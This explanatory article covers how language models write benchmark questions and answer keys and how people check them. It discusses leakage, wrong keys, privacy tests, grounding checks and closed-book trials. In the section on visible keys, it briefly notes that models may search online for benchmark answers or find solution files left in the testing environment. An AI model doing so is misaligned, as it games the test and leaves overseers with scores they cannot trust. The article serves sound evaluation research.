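# Benchmark Questions and Answers Written by Language Models and Checked by People: Leakage and Accuracy

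## What is a benchmark item written by a language model?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers give AI models to measure an ability and compare the models on it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a widely used example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is an exact match with a stored answer. Each unit of a benchmark is an *item*, which consists of a query, a *reference answer* (the key, for short) and any accompanying text. The score is usually the share of items on which the model's reply agrees with the key.

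Among the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 43.3% contained items that people wrote by hand, 42.6% reused older benchmarks, and 31.2% contained material that a language model generated. These categories overlap. The review covers conference papers only up to 2024, so the share of benchmarks with model-written material is probably higher now.

Benchmark builders use language models to write items mainly because human labour is expensive. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* that one reference answer in medicine may require a physician to read a patient's chart and exercise clinical judgment. Benchmarks that physicians label in full therefore stay small, but sound statistics need many items. A language model can write a thousand items for a few dollars, and quickly enough to keep up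 with new material. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) had a model write questions about additions to the video game Minecraft that the game's wiki documented only after March 2025. When newer models have learned those pages in training, the builders can move the cut-off date forward and repeat the procedure.

The builder usually chooses a *target fact*, the information the item should test, and a *context*, the document, conversation or record that contains it. A language model, the *generator*, receives the fact and some of its surroundings and writes the query and the reference answer. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a test of personalised chatbots, was built this way. Each question and answer was generated from a known preference of an imaginary user and the snippet of conversation that revealed it. The question was then placed at the end of the conversation. The benchmark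 set holds 5,000 such pairs.

### One item and four faults

Suppose Maya has been chatting with an assistant for months. While asking for help with an email, she mentions that she has coeliac disease, an illness in which gluten, a protein in wheat, barley and rye, damages the gut. The long chat is the context and her illness is the target fact. The generator writes the query "What should I pack to eat on the train?" and the reference answer "a meal without gluten". The tested model receives the chat and the query and replies in its own words. Many different meals would be correct, so the reply can't be graded by exact match. Instead, a *judge model*, a second language model that grades answers, decides whether the proposed meal fits the reference answer. A tested model that does not take the illness into account will probably suggest a sandwich and fail.

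*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gives the example of a user who reveals a peanut allergy in an email that a chatbot is polishing. In a later session, the user asks for a Thai dish, and the chatbot recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. The paper's benchmark contains 1,000 user preferences. For each, GPT-5 wrote a direct question that checks whether the assistant remembers the preference and an everyday request where the preference should matter. GPT-5 also graded the replies.

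A small change in wording can ruin Maya's item. If the generator writes "Which gluten-free lunch should I pack?", a model that has never seen the chat can pass by naming any gluten-free lunch. This is *leakage*, which means any way of answering an item without using the target fact as intended. The generator can easily make this mistake because the fact is in its context when it writes the question. In their prompt, Feng and colleagues told GPT-5 not to mention the preference in the everyday request.

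A query that never mentions the illness can also be answerable without knowing about it. For example, if the query is "Is there anything I should check before I buy food at the station?" and the key is "read the ingredients and ask about allergens", any cautious assistant would give that answer to anybody. Feng and colleagues found a mild form of this problem when they asked four models their direct questions without any conversation history. The models passed fewer than 3% of the questions overall, but the rate reached 9.0% for questions about emotional matters, where a sympathetic stock reply sometimes matched the key. The choice of target fact can cause the same problem. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) warn against using predictable preferences, such as a dislike of fast food, because a model can satisfy them by common sense.

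A model can pass even the sound version of the item by luck. Rice salad is an ordinary thing to take on a train, and if one generic reply in five suggests food without gluten, a model with no memory of Maya will score about 20% on items of this sort. For the everyday requests, Feng and colleagues addressed this by showing the judge two replies from the same underlying model, one with access to the conversation history and one without. The first reply passes only if it takes the preference into account in a way that the second does not. This prevents lucky passes, but if the reply without memory is already suitable, an assistant that did remember has little room to show it.

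The third fault, a *wrong key*, is in the answer. Suppose the generator leaves the query unchanged but writes the key "a rye sandwich", perhaps confusing food without wheat with food without gluten. Rye contains gluten, so the key is false. An assistant that remembers the illness and proposes rice salad then fails, while one that has forgotten it and proposes rye bread passes. A key can also be wrong in less obvious ways. "A meal without nuts" would be wrong because nothing in the chat supports it, and "rice salad" alone would be wrong if the judge then rejected corn tortillas, which are just as safe.

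Ye and colleagues treat a stored label as an estimate, which can be wrong, of the answer a conscientious physician would give. They audited MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark that asks models to compute medical risk scores from patient notes. Its builders used GPT-4 to extract the clinical details, and scripts then calculated the labels from them. At least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the note.

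Finally, the generator may write the key "Since you have coeliac disease, pack rice salad". This answer is true and its advice is safe, but it states the target fact outright. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the test and who can read the answer.

### When an answer may state the target

Naming the illness in the answer key usually does no harm, because the tested model sees the chat and the query but only the judge sees the key. It even helps the judge, who learns why bread is unacceptable and can assess lunches that the generator never thought of. In some benchmarks, the tested model is also expected to name the fact. Guo and colleagues grade replies partly on "preference awareness", reasoning that a model that has used a preference will mention it in its answer.

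Mentioning a personal fact in the answer key becomes a fault when the item tests whether a model can keep that fact private. If Maya has not told her colleagues about her illness and asks the assistant to write them a note about what she will bring to a shared lunch, a good note says only that she is bringing rice salad. If the answer key is "Since I have coeliac disease, I'm bringing rice salad", the judge will reward the disclosure that the item should catch. Several benchmarks test this kind of discretion. CIMemories, as *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes it, gives a model more than 100 facts about an invented person and labels, for each fact and task, whether sharing would be inappropriate, as with medical history in a loan application. In *VoxPrivacy* (2026), a privacy test for models that converse by speech, any reply that repeats the secret keyword counts as a leak, even one as bland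 as "Public speaking must be very frightening."

*InferPriv* (2026) applies an even stricter standard, examining whether assistants give away a person's health, religion or finances through indirect clues in routine messages. By that standard, a note in which Maya asks her colleagues to keep bread away from her plate might reveal too much, although it names no illness.

The answer key for a test of discretion must therefore list both what the reply should contain and what it must leave out, or a model could pass by saying nothing useful. *HEAMS* (2026) has both lists, with 2,110 fields that a reply may disclose and 1,914 that it may not, across 729 tasks. A model with the whole memory in its context gave a helpful reply in 94.65% of tasks but leaked about half of the forbidden fields. Without any memory, it leaked almost nothing but was helpful in only 33.88% of tasks. Its replies were both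 helpful and free of leaks in 29.08% of tasks with the memory and 33.20% without it.

An answer that states the target fact can also leak it to later items, because some benchmarks run several queries in one continuing conversation. If the assistant's first turn reads "Since you have coeliac disease, pack rice salad", and the next query asks what Maya should order at a café, the tested model can take the fact from that turn instead of finding it in months of chat.

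An experiment in *StreamMemBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much this can matter. The benchmark uses recordings from wearable devices and gives a memory system two requests that depend on the same fact. Between the requests, a simulated user comments on the first reply and, if it was wrong, supplies the missing fact. In 160 paired trials across eight systems, the pass rate on the second request was 27.5% when the system had not stored the first exchange and 40.6% when it had. The gain was 15.4 points after a correction and 5.4 after a confirmation. Liu and colleagues wanted to measure this learning from feedback, but in a benchmark presented as a test of memory for the original recording, the same 13-point gain would be an error. Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by running the direct question and the everyday request in separate sessions.

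What counts as leakage depends on the purpose of the test. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), the assistant is supposed to learn a simulated user's preference from whether the user accepts, rejects or corrects what it does. The paper's rules therefore count a message as a leak only if it gives the preference away by another route, for example by naming the setting.

The remaining danger is that the tested model can see the key. In a multiple-choice item it always can, because the correct answer is one of the options. An option that begins "Since you have coeliac disease" reveals the illness to the model even if it has not read the chat. In other formats the exposure is accidental. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that models may search for benchmark answers online or find solution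 files that someone left in the testing environment. Any visible key spoils its own item, and one that also states the target can spoil every other item about Maya's diet.

### What a sound item requires

Two requirements follow. The item must depend on the target fact without disclosing it, and the key must be true.

Liu and colleagues write the first requirement as two conditions on a query *T* and a piece of evidence *a*. Leak(*T*, *a*) = 0 means that the query does not reveal the evidence, and Need(*T*, *a*) = 1 means that an answer which ignores the evidence will be incomplete, generic or wrong. They also require the query to sound like something a person would plausibly ask. The Leak and Need conditions are hard to satisfy together, because the easiest way to make a query need a fact is to hint at it. In a good query, the situation makes the evidence necessary. *Do LLMs Recognize Your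 Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who dislikes jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. The question does not mention music, yet a standard list of the city's attractions will probably go against the user's wishes. Maya's train journey works the same way, because the default food for a train is a sandwich.

Direct questions about memory meet the first requirement less well. Feng and colleagues used the question "Do I have seasonal pollen allergies?", whose key begins with "yes", so a model that answered yes to everything would pass it. The four models without any history passed few of these questions, probably in part because they readily answered that they did not know.

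The key has to be correct for the whole context, including the parts the generator was not given. If Maya wrote a month later that a second doctor had ruled out coeliac disease, "a meal without gluten" would no longer be the right answer, even if it fitted the snippet the generator was given. Such reversals can be common in synthetic conversations, where builders include them on purpose. Feng and colleagues took their conversations from *PersonaMem-v2* and found that 81.7% of the preferences they wanted to test came with a message in which the user changed the preference or asked the chatbot to forget it. They removed all these messages.

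No generator meets both requirements every time, so builders keep people in the process. Ye and colleagues also note a circularity, because AI systems now help build the tests that people use to judge AI systems. People mostly check items and leave the writing to the model, because checking takes less work. Bean and colleagues advise builders to verify the quality of all items, especially in large or automatically generated sets. For part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a test of factual accuracy, three independent annotators verified each question and answer. Thakur and colleagues screened the Minecraft questions with a second model, then personally read all the questions about new additions. They removed 21, including questions about steel, a material the game does not have, and one about a creeper attacking with a diamond sword, when creepers attack by exploding.

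## How does a model turn a fact and its context into a question and answer?

Most builders who use a language model first choose source documents, then pick the facts to test and write a prompt. The model generates more items than they need, and they filter these, remove duplicates and record the version of the benchmark. Any step can introduce a leak or a wrong answer key, and later steps catch only some of these errors.

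Two published systems automate the whole process. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) is free software that turns any collection of documents into a test. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does the same with the day's news.

### Choosing sources and target facts

Whether a tested model can answer from memory depends largely on the source, so both teams look for recent text, as the builders of the Minecraft questions did. Shashidhar and colleagues collected 7,368 documents that appeared after 1 March 2025. Li and colleagues download the articles that 29 news outlets published in the previous 24 hours.

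New documents also contain many old facts, however. One of OKBench's sample questions, from February 2025, is about the year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed. The answer, 1957, had been in his biographies for years. Another question is about the boxer George Foreman's date of birth. The wrong options are dates in 1974, 2009 and 2011, so a model that knows Foreman was world champion in 1973 can find the right date by elimination.

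Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Memory Alignment*, instead wanted to test facts that models should already know. They took their material from Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and kept only entries with at least half a million views, because obscure entries led to questions about useless details. They also dropped descriptions shorter than 100 characters and truncated the rest at 800, since models extract facts less reliably from long texts. If the missing text contains an exception or a correction, the answer key may be true of the extract but false of the full entry.

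In YourBench and OKBench, the generator also picks the target facts. Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to write five questions about different facts in each article. Letting the generator pick the facts saves labour, but the builder then has no list of target facts to check the questions against. For a test of memory like Maya's, the builder would normally choose the fact first.

### What the generator reads

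Shashidhar and colleagues give the generator a document's title, a summary and one passage, because the whole document can distract it and a short passage may make little sense alone. For questions that combine several facts, their software picks several passages at random. To divide the document into passages, the software converts every sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It starts a new passage where neighbouring sentences differ too much or the current passage grows too long. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, summarises the whole document, typically in three to five sentences.

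In Maya's case, the passage would be the exchange about the email. A later reversal of her diagnosis could reach the generator only through the summary, which could easily omit it because it covers months of chat in five sentences. The summary may also contain an error, which the generator can copy into the answer key.

### Writing the prompt

Generation prompts consist largely of prohibitions. Shashidhar and colleagues wrote "NEVER include phrases like 'as per the text'", because a question should make sense to a reader without the document. Li and colleagues also banned such phrases, and they required GPT-4.1 to use full names instead of phrases like "the official" and to date anything that might change, as in "as of February 26, 2025".

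These rules make a query clear, but every identifying detail is also a clue to the answer. One OKBench question asks which person from the psychiatry department at the University of Cambridge stressed the need for new dementia treatments. Two of the four people offered as options work for Fox News, so a model that recognises them can rule them out without knowing anything about the article.

Li and colleagues anticipated that some questions might be answerable without the article, so they asked GPT-4.1 for questions with "low no-context accuracy", meaning ones that only a reader of the article could answer. GPT-4.1 cannot ensure this as it writes, because it has the article in its context and cannot test how another model would answer without it. When Li and colleagues later gave the questions to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, without the article, it answered 60% correctly, compared with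 the 25% expected from guessing.

A prompt for Maya's item might read: "Write a request that Maya could plausibly make some weeks later. A good reply must take her coeliac disease into account. Do not mention the illness, gluten, wheat, her stomach or any special diet. Write a reference answer and copy out the sentence from the chat that supports it." Each forbidden topic rules out one way the query could leak her illness, but the builder has to think of these topics in advance, and the generator may still ignore an instruction.

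The prompt also affects the key. Li and colleagues required the correct option to be a name, place, date, number or similar item copied from the article, which makes grading easy and the model less likely to invent an answer. Maya's key can't be copied from the chat, because the chat doesn't include what she should eat on a train. The generator has to infer the answer from the diagnosis and can get it wrong, as it did with the rye sandwich.

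### Writing too many items and filtering them

Builders ask for more items than they need because they expect to discard some. Shashidhar and colleagues, who tried 26 models, recommend using several from different companies because each model has its own tendencies. Human raters found 96% of the questions by OpenAI's o3 mini valid, but those questions were the least varied. Qwen2.5 32B, a Chinese model, wrote the most varied set, of which 81% were valid.

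Fixed quotas can produce weak questions. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for up to three questions per encyclopedia entry. It wrote 192,927 questions from 64,315 entries, 18 short of the maximum, so it almost never wrote fewer than three for an entry. Shashidhar and colleagues instead told their models to write more questions for richer passages, and none for passages that contained only menus, advertisements or other web page clutter.

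Language models often filter the questions as well. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to look for four kinds of bad question they had noticed: those about obscure matters, those with several correct answers, those with a wrong answer key, and those that were unclear out of context. They removed 11,751 questions, about 6% of the total. In a sample of 1,000 of the remaining questions, about 86% were of high quality. At that rate, the filter missed roughly twice as many bad questions as it removed. One likely reason is that GPT-4 judged each question without the encyclopedia text. It answered only 66% of the questions on the finished test correctly from memory, so it often lacked the knowledge to notice a wrong answer key.

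OKBench has a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 checks the questions that GPT-4.1 wrote, and rejects any that break one of four rules:

- The question must not refer to the article.
- Its dates must be accurate and clear.
- It must name people and organisations explicitly.
- It must not refer vaguely to an event or study, as in "the incident".

The validation prompt contains the item but not the article, so the model can judge whether a date is clearly worded but can't compare it with the source. The four rules address clarity, not whether the key is true or whether the question is answerable without the article. The checker and the writer are the same model, so they probably share blind spots. Human reviewers found 92% of a sample clear.

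Maya's item with the key "a rye sandwich" would satisfy all four rules. The query is clear, does not mention the chat as a source, and contains nothing out of date.

### What an exact quotation proves

YourBench has a stricter safeguard against invented answers. For each answer, the generator must cite one or more exact quotations from the passage, and a program then checks that the quotations appear there.

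The program compares a citation *c* with every stretch of text *s* in the passage and keeps the best match:

match(*c*) = the highest value of 2 × LCS(*c*, *s*) / (|*c*| + |*s*|)

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. Vertical bars denote a text's length in characters. A word-for-word quotation scores 1. An item's grounding score is the mean score of its citations, or 0 if it has none, and the software keeps the item only if this score exceeds 0.85. Shashidhar and colleagues chose the threshold by trial so that small copying errors would not eliminate good items.

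Each question-answer pair gets a score, but the program calculates it without using the question or the answer. It checks whether the passage contains the quotation, but not whether the answer follows from the quotation.

Shashidhar and colleagues print an example that their human raters rejected. The question is how many children a woman had, and the answer, four, is correct. The cited sentence, which begins "She was always positive", is in the passage but does not mention children. The number appears in the sentence before it.

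Another rejected item has a citation that doesn't support its answer. A relative of the baby's father had told an Idaho senate committee about a baby who died at a daycare centre, and the question is how the death influenced the testimony on a bill to loosen daycare rules. According to the answer, the story moved the committee members and did much to strengthen the opposition. The citation is a genuine quotation about the mother learning of the death, but it contains nothing about the committee's reaction. The committee later passed the bill by five votes to four.

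Tolerating small errors also lets some serious misquotes pass. Suppose Maya wrote "My doctor says I can't eat rye bread" and the generator quotes her as "My doctor says I can eat rye bread". The misquote reverses her meaning, but it differs by only two characters, so the match is 0.97, well above the threshold. Averaging can hide worse errors. An item with three perfect citations and one that scores only 0.5 passes because the mean is 0.875.

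A citation is still useful because it helps a human checker find the relevant text, and an item is suspect if its quotation isn't in the passage. But a generator that misunderstands coeliac disease can quote Maya's diagnosis accurately and still wrongly recommend rye, which contains gluten.

### Duplicates, versions and costs

Several generators working on overlapping passages often produce the same question. To remove repeats, Shashidhar and colleagues convert each question into an embedding and group the questions with DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that forms clusters where points lie close together. Two questions count as close if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction, exceeds 0.9. The software keeps one question from each cluster and gives it a weight equal to the cluster's size, on the theory that a fact is important if many generators produced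 questions about it.

"What should I pack to eat on the train?" and "What food should I take on the train?" would probably be put in the same cluster. If one has the key "a meal without gluten" and the other "a rye sandwich", the software will keep one of them without comparing the keys, because it clusters only the questions. Comparing the keys would have been an easy way to notice that one was wrong. If the software keeps the question with the rye sandwich key, that question counts double in the final score.

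The last step is to record what was made and how. This matters more for OKBench than for most benchmarks because the news changes daily and the generator's output varies from run to run. Two users who build a test on the same afternoon will get different questions. Li and colleagues give each set a signature containing the generator's exact version, its settings (such as how much randomness it uses), the date and time, and a random code. The signature identifies a set but cannot recreate it, so they ask users to share the questions too. The signature also omits the wording of the prompt, although changing one prohibition there could alter the amount of leakage. Builders who later correct a wrong key also need a new version number, or scores from before and after the correction will wrongly appear comparable.

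Li and colleagues paid $2.48 for writing and $1.73 for validation in a run of 2,350 questions, a total of $4.21, or less than a fifth of a cent per question. A person who spent one minute on each question would need 39 hours to check them all, so human checking becomes the main expense.

### Queries that must not name their target

Some benchmarks need queries that describe a target without naming it. In a tip-of-the-tongue search, a person remembers a film, a place or an actor but not the name, and describes what they remember in the hope that somebody or something will recognise it. The name is the answer, so a query that contains it is useless for the benchmark.

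He, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Tip of the Tongue Query Elicitation for Simulated Evaluation*, had GPT-4o write tip-of-the-tongue queries. The model first condenses the target's Wikipedia page into two paragraphs. For films, the researchers prompt it to focus on the plot and ignore the names of the director and actors, which removes some clues before the query is written. GPT-4o then receives the summary and the film's title, and writes a forum post of about 200 words in the role of someone who saw the film long ago and has forgotten its title.

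The final prompt gives GPT-4o seven required rules and seven optional ones. The model must not name the film or its actors, and it must refer to characters by role or description. It may add an anecdote about when the person saw the film, or "a few incorrect or mixed-up details". A program then searches the post for the film's name. If the name appears, GPT-4o tries again with the same prompt, up to three times. If the name still appears, the program discards the post.

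He et al. chose the prompt by experiment. They ranked 40 search systems on the generated queries and again on real forum posts about the same films, then measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. An early version relied only on information about the film that the model had retained from training, and adding the Wikipedia summary raised tau from 0.26 to 0.49. Later, making seven of the prompt's 14 rules compulsory and seven optional, instead of treating them all equally, raised tau from 0.66 to 0.76.

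The deliberate mistakes make the posts more lifelike, since real people misremember films, but they also make the answer key less reliable. A description with two false details may fit another film better than the intended one, and the name check can't detect this.

The method soon went into wider use at TREC, an annual competition for search systems run by the US standards agency NIST. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models wrote 300 of that year's 622 test queries. The organisers picked 50 subject categories and six Wikipedia pages in each. GPT-4o wrote the queries for half of the pages, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, wrote the rest. GPT-4o summarised all the pages, so an error in a summary could carry over into either model's queries. The adapted prompt also extended the ban on the target's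 name to "any exact identifiers", such as titles, brands and people's names.

One of GPT-4o's queries describes a cheese from a region bordering Switzerland that local people simmer in a pot with water or something creamier, often with garlic. The expected answer is metton. A reader who knows the region might well answer cancoillotte, the runny cheese people make by melting metton this way. The query complies with the prohibitions, but it arguably has two reasonable answers.

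He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation*, extended the method to Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and produced 5,000 queries in each of these languages and in English. They sampled from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages so that the targets would be things people might half remember. English instructions worked better for Japanese queries. English pages were a better source than Chinese pages for Chinese queries about subjects that had both, but Korean pages worked better for Korean queries.

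Every query in the multilingual set passed the name check within the permitted retries, so the program discarded none. GPT-4o can evidently avoid a given string of characters, but it is much less certain that the queries conceal their targets.

### What a name check misses

A string check finds little beyond the exact name. In Maya's case, a search for "coeliac disease" would miss the American spelling "celiac" and the older name "sprue". In the multilingual set, a program that looked only for a film's Japanese title would miss its English one. Builders can reduce this problem with a list of aliases, such as Wikipedia's redirects, which lead from alternative names to the right page.

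Related words are harder to list. *SynthWorlds* (2025) replaces real names with invented ones to test whether models can reason about documents without recognising them. The procedure renames only things whose labels begin with a capital letter, so it leaves the chemical element einsteinium unchanged. A sentence saying that einsteinium is named after a scientist then reveals that he is Albert Einstein, even though his own name has been replaced. The builders removed the pages where they saw this could happen, but had no general remedy.

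A description can also identify its target without any telltale word. TREC's *gemini-retrieval* (2025) records that one team gave the TREC 2025 queries to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it to name up to 20 Wikipedia pages that each query might describe. Arguello and colleagues reported that this found the right page for 35% of the 622 queries, which included some written by people. Tip-of-the-tongue tests are meant to test whether a system can recognise the target, but the same success would undermine a benchmark meant to measure how well a system searches a collection of documents, because the model could name the target from memory without searching.

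In Maya's case, a query is always faulty if a model can recognize the fact from the query alone. Suppose the generator writes "What can I bake for my birthday now that ordinary flour makes me ill?" The query passes the string check because it contains neither "coeliac" nor "gluten", but almost any model will suggest a gluten-free cake. The builder can detect this fault by giving the query to a model that has never seen the chat.

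## How can an item give away its target, and how is that detected?

In a *closed-book trial*, a model answers a query without having seen the context. This is the broadest test for leakage because it also catches clues that the builder never thought of. People can take the same test, though they know fewer facts. The repair depends on where the clue is, but the trial does not show whether it is in the query, the answer options, another item or what the model learned in training.

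### Queries that state or hint at the target

The plainest leak is a query that contains the target fact. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents use what they remember about a user when they operate software tools. Its builders reject three kinds of leaking query:

- In direct leakage, the query contains the remembered value. The memory records that a user wants to visit Seattle, and the query names Seattle.
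- In partial leakage, the query contains a distinctive fragment, such as the last digits of the account number AX-9920.
- In semantic leakage, the query describes the value so closely that nobody needs the memory. "Find me a place that serves pasta and pizza" gives away that the cuisine is Italian.

A string search finds direct and partial leaks, and the builders used its result when annotators had missed an exact match. The search misses semantic leaks, as does the name check on tip-of-the-tongue queries. Annotators check for semantic leaks using a rule called Information Necessity, which rejects an item if a competent agent could work out every value the tool needs from the query and the tool's description alone.

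A language model can look for such leaks on a larger scale. Sharif, Vosoughi and Singh (2026), in *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries*, used one while developing questions that help a model find facts in medical reports. Their questions risked leaking answers, though they were not for a benchmark, because the generator was given the correct answers as it wrote. In each round, GPT-OSS-120B compared the questions with the answers and rewrote any that gave an answer away. Its prompt forbids "Is the patient's hemoglobin 7.2 g/dL?" and allows "What hematological abnormalities were identified?"

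Before the rewriting, 42% to 55% of the question sets contained a leak, depending on the collection of reports. Sharif and colleagues then inspected 600 rewritten sets and found that five (0.83%) still leaked. They call this the false negative rate, but that term usually means the share of leaking sets that a check misses. By that definition, the rate would be just under 2%, or five of roughly 280, if about 46% of the 600 sets leaked at first, as in the experiment overall.

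That is a good result, but only under a narrow definition of leakage. The prompt allows questions that name the right organ system or class of treatment, and these still help. On one collection of case reports, five extraction models averaged an F1 score (which combines completeness and precision) of 87.2 when the question writer had seen the answers, and 54.6 when it had not. Part of this gap arises because untargeted questions lead models to list irrelevant findings. The purpose of the work was better extraction, but in a benchmark, a question that points to the right organ system contains a hint.

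Leaks seem to be much rarer when a generator writes one question about one fact. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CO-LMLM*, needed questions to train a language model that looks up facts instead of memorising them. A small generator read a Wikipedia article in which another program had marked a fact, and wrote a question with that fact as its answer. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, then examined 790 sets of fact, question and answer, and the researchers went through several of the documents themselves. It found fault with 189 of the 790. The paper gives leakage as a share of these errors, from which the share of all items follows:

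| Fault in the question | Share of the 189 errors | Number | Share of all 790 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals information from later in the article | 7.4% | 14 | 1.8% |
| Reveals the answer | 1.1% | 2 | 0.3% |
| Either | 8.5% | 16 | 2.0% |

The 2% is a minimum because each faulty item counts toward only one primary error. A question that leaked and also didn't match its answer might be counted only as a mismatch.

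The contrast with the medical questions arises partly because Sharif and colleagues counted sets with at least one leaking question, rather than individual questions. If each question leaked 12% of the time, independently of the others, 47% of sets of five would contain a leak. Their generator also revised its questions repeatedly to make the extraction model find the known answers, which is easiest to do by giving the answers away.

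A small sample can miss a 2% leakage rate. *MemCog* (2026), a benchmark of conversational memory, reports that two annotators found no leaking query in a random sample of 125. If 2% of the items leaked, a sample of that size would contain none about 8% of the time.

### Questions that skip a step

Some items require several facts in sequence. *HopWeaver* (2025) defines a bridge question as one that requires the reader to connect facts from different documents through something they have in common. For example, "What nationality is the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*?" requires one document to identify the director, Guillermo del Toro, and another to establish that he is Mexican. If the generator instead writes "What nationality is Guillermo del Toro, who directed *Pan's Labyrinth*?", the reader no longer needs the first document. Searching the question for the answer, "Mexican", doesn't detect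 this leak, because the question gives away only the intermediate step.

The documents can also contain a shortcut. If the article about the film mentions that its director is Mexican, the question can be answered without the second document, however carefully the generator words it. *HopWeaver* therefore requires that no single document connect two things that are not neighbours in the chain.

*WebWalker* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to look for such shortcuts. GPT-4o wrote the benchmark's 680 questions about the websites of conferences, universities, organisations and games, and half of them are meant to require two web pages. For two-page questions, the judge received both pages, the question and the answer, and was told to reject the item if one page was enough or if one page supplied only background. For single-page questions, the judge also received a page representing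 what the reader already knew, and rejected the item if that page contained the answer.

The judge has both pages in its context, so it can only estimate whether a reader could answer with one. To test this more directly, the builder can run a model on the item four times: with neither page, with each page alone, and with both. The model should answer a sound two-page item correctly only when it has both pages. If the query names Guillermo del Toro, the model will answer correctly with only the page about him, which shows the builder which step leaked.

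The order of the checks also matters, because in Wu and colleagues' procedure people may rewrite a question after the judge has approved it. A small clarification, such as adding the director's name, could then restore the shortcut the judge had checked for.

### Answer options that betray the key

Suppose Maya's item offers four lunches: a cheese sandwich, a rye roll, a slice of pizza, and "rice salad, because it contains no wheat, barley or rye". The last option is the longest and the only one that includes a reason, so a model can choose it without knowing anything about Maya.

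*SUREON* (2026), a benchmark about surgical videos, reports that its correct answers were longer than its original wrong options. The test for this cue is to give a model the question and the options without the video. If the options don't give away the answer, accuracy should fall to chance, which is about 25% with three wrong options and 14.3% with six. Grammar can also be a cue. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) describes model-written quizzes for data science courses in which some questions had a negation in every wrong option but not in the correct one.

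A more severe test removes the question as well. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. Where a benchmark had no separate training set, they trained the model on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Their results include MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and three benchmarks that models helped to write:

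| Benchmark | Source of the options | Options-only accuracy | Chance | Accuracy corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Human exams | 39% | 25% | 19% |
| YourBench's replica of MMLU | A language model | 61% | 25% | 48% |
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU, with wrong options added by GPT-4 Turbo | 41% | 10% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | Experts and a language model | 34% | 10% | 27% |

The last column is (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). It assumes that the model either recognises the correct option or guesses at random, and that the YourBench questions have four options, like those of MMLU. By this estimate, the options alone give away the answers to almost half of the fully model-written questions, compared with about a fifth of the human-written ones.

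But without this training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro instead of 41%. The gain from training shows that right and wrong options differ in some regular way, but a tested model may not have learned the pattern, or may not use it when it is also given the question. Tests with and without training can also differ on which options are better. In *SUREON*, one way of choosing wrong options made them harder for a trained model to identify but left them easy for an untrained one.

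*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is often harmless when a model answers correctly after seeing only the options. In one example, the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might take a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer that, which requires the knowledge the item was written to test.

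To separate these cases, they asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose an answer from the options and guess the missing question. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the majority's answer was right and the guessed question did not match the real one. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the options-only success rate was 83%, but only 6% of the items had a shortcut by this definition. GPT-5 judged whether the questions matched, and it agreed with human labels 82% of the time.

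By this measure, MMLU and MMLU-Pro both have a shortcut rate of 12%, although Chandak's trained model did relatively better on MMLU-Pro. The results are compatible because Balepur used untrained models and excluded cases where the models had reconstructed the question. That exclusion is reasonable for a test of general knowledge.

It does not work for Maya's item. A model shown only the options (a sandwich, a rye roll, a pizza and a rice salad) can easily guess that the question is about a gluten-free diet without using the chat. If an item is meant to test whether a model uses context, reliably answering it correctly from the options alone is leakage, even if the model reasoned well to get there.

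### Other items and metadata

An item can be sound on its own and still give away the answer to another. One question in Feldman's sample was "What position did Arun Kumar Sharma hold before becoming a reader?" The question doesn't contain its own answer, assistant lecturer, but it does reveal that Sharma later became a reader (a senior academic post), a fact the article mentions only afterwards. If another item asks what post Sharma took in 1962, a model given both can answer it without the article.

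*VideoMemBench* (2026) has chains of questions about a video, in which later questions depend on earlier answers. To detect leaks, Claude Opus 4.8 compares each later question with the earlier questions and answers it depends on. For example, if an earlier answer was "the flour in the red bowl", the later question "How much of the flour identified earlier is used?" counts as a leak because "flour" reveals part of that answer, even if the model being tested still needs the answer to identify the bowl. A question also may not repeat identifying details of an earlier scene, but it can refer to "the moment discussed in T3", where T3 is the third turn.

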